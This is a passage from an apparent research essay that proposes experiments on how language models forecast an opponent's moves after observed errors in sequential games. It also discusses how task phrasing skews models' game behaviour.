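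In the table, longer games also have more errors, but researchers can separate the two by letting a referee make some of the early moves. In a nine-move game, Ann normally makes four errors before Bob's last choice. If the referee makes the first four moves, she makes only two. Having the referee make every move before Bob's last choice tests whether the model understands that choice at all.

A model that fits Taşdemir's definition would keep its forecast steady through n errors and might change it sharply after the next. A model that updates by Bayes' rule and allows for slips would lower its forecast gradually. Researchers could also ask the model before play to forecast what Ann would do if she had already continued several times. Comparing this forecast with the one made during play would test whether models treat imagined errors like real ones. Applying the theorem to observed deviations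 assumes that they do.

Asking a model for a forecast can change how it plays, so the researchers should ask one copy for the forecast and record another copy's choice. They could then tell some copies that Ann sometimes makes mistakes, or that she is a person, another AI or a copy of the same model. Reny's game would also test how the model explains an unexpected move, because Bob expects Ann to stop at v3 if he treats her first move as a mistake and to continue if he treats it as part of a plan.

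Experiments on this question need careful wording. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o treated the game as the familiar prisoner's dilemma even after the experimenters had changed the payoffs. Zheng and colleagues found that models cooperated 16% of the time when told that a game had one round, but 33% when told that it would continue with a probability of zero, which is equivalent. Using an unfamiliar game with neutral labels, and asking the models about its payoffs, would reduce such problems.

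Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* inserts one deviation but does not ask the agent for a forecast. Das and Dube measure beliefs directly, but they do not insert a set number of errors or tell the model how long the game is.
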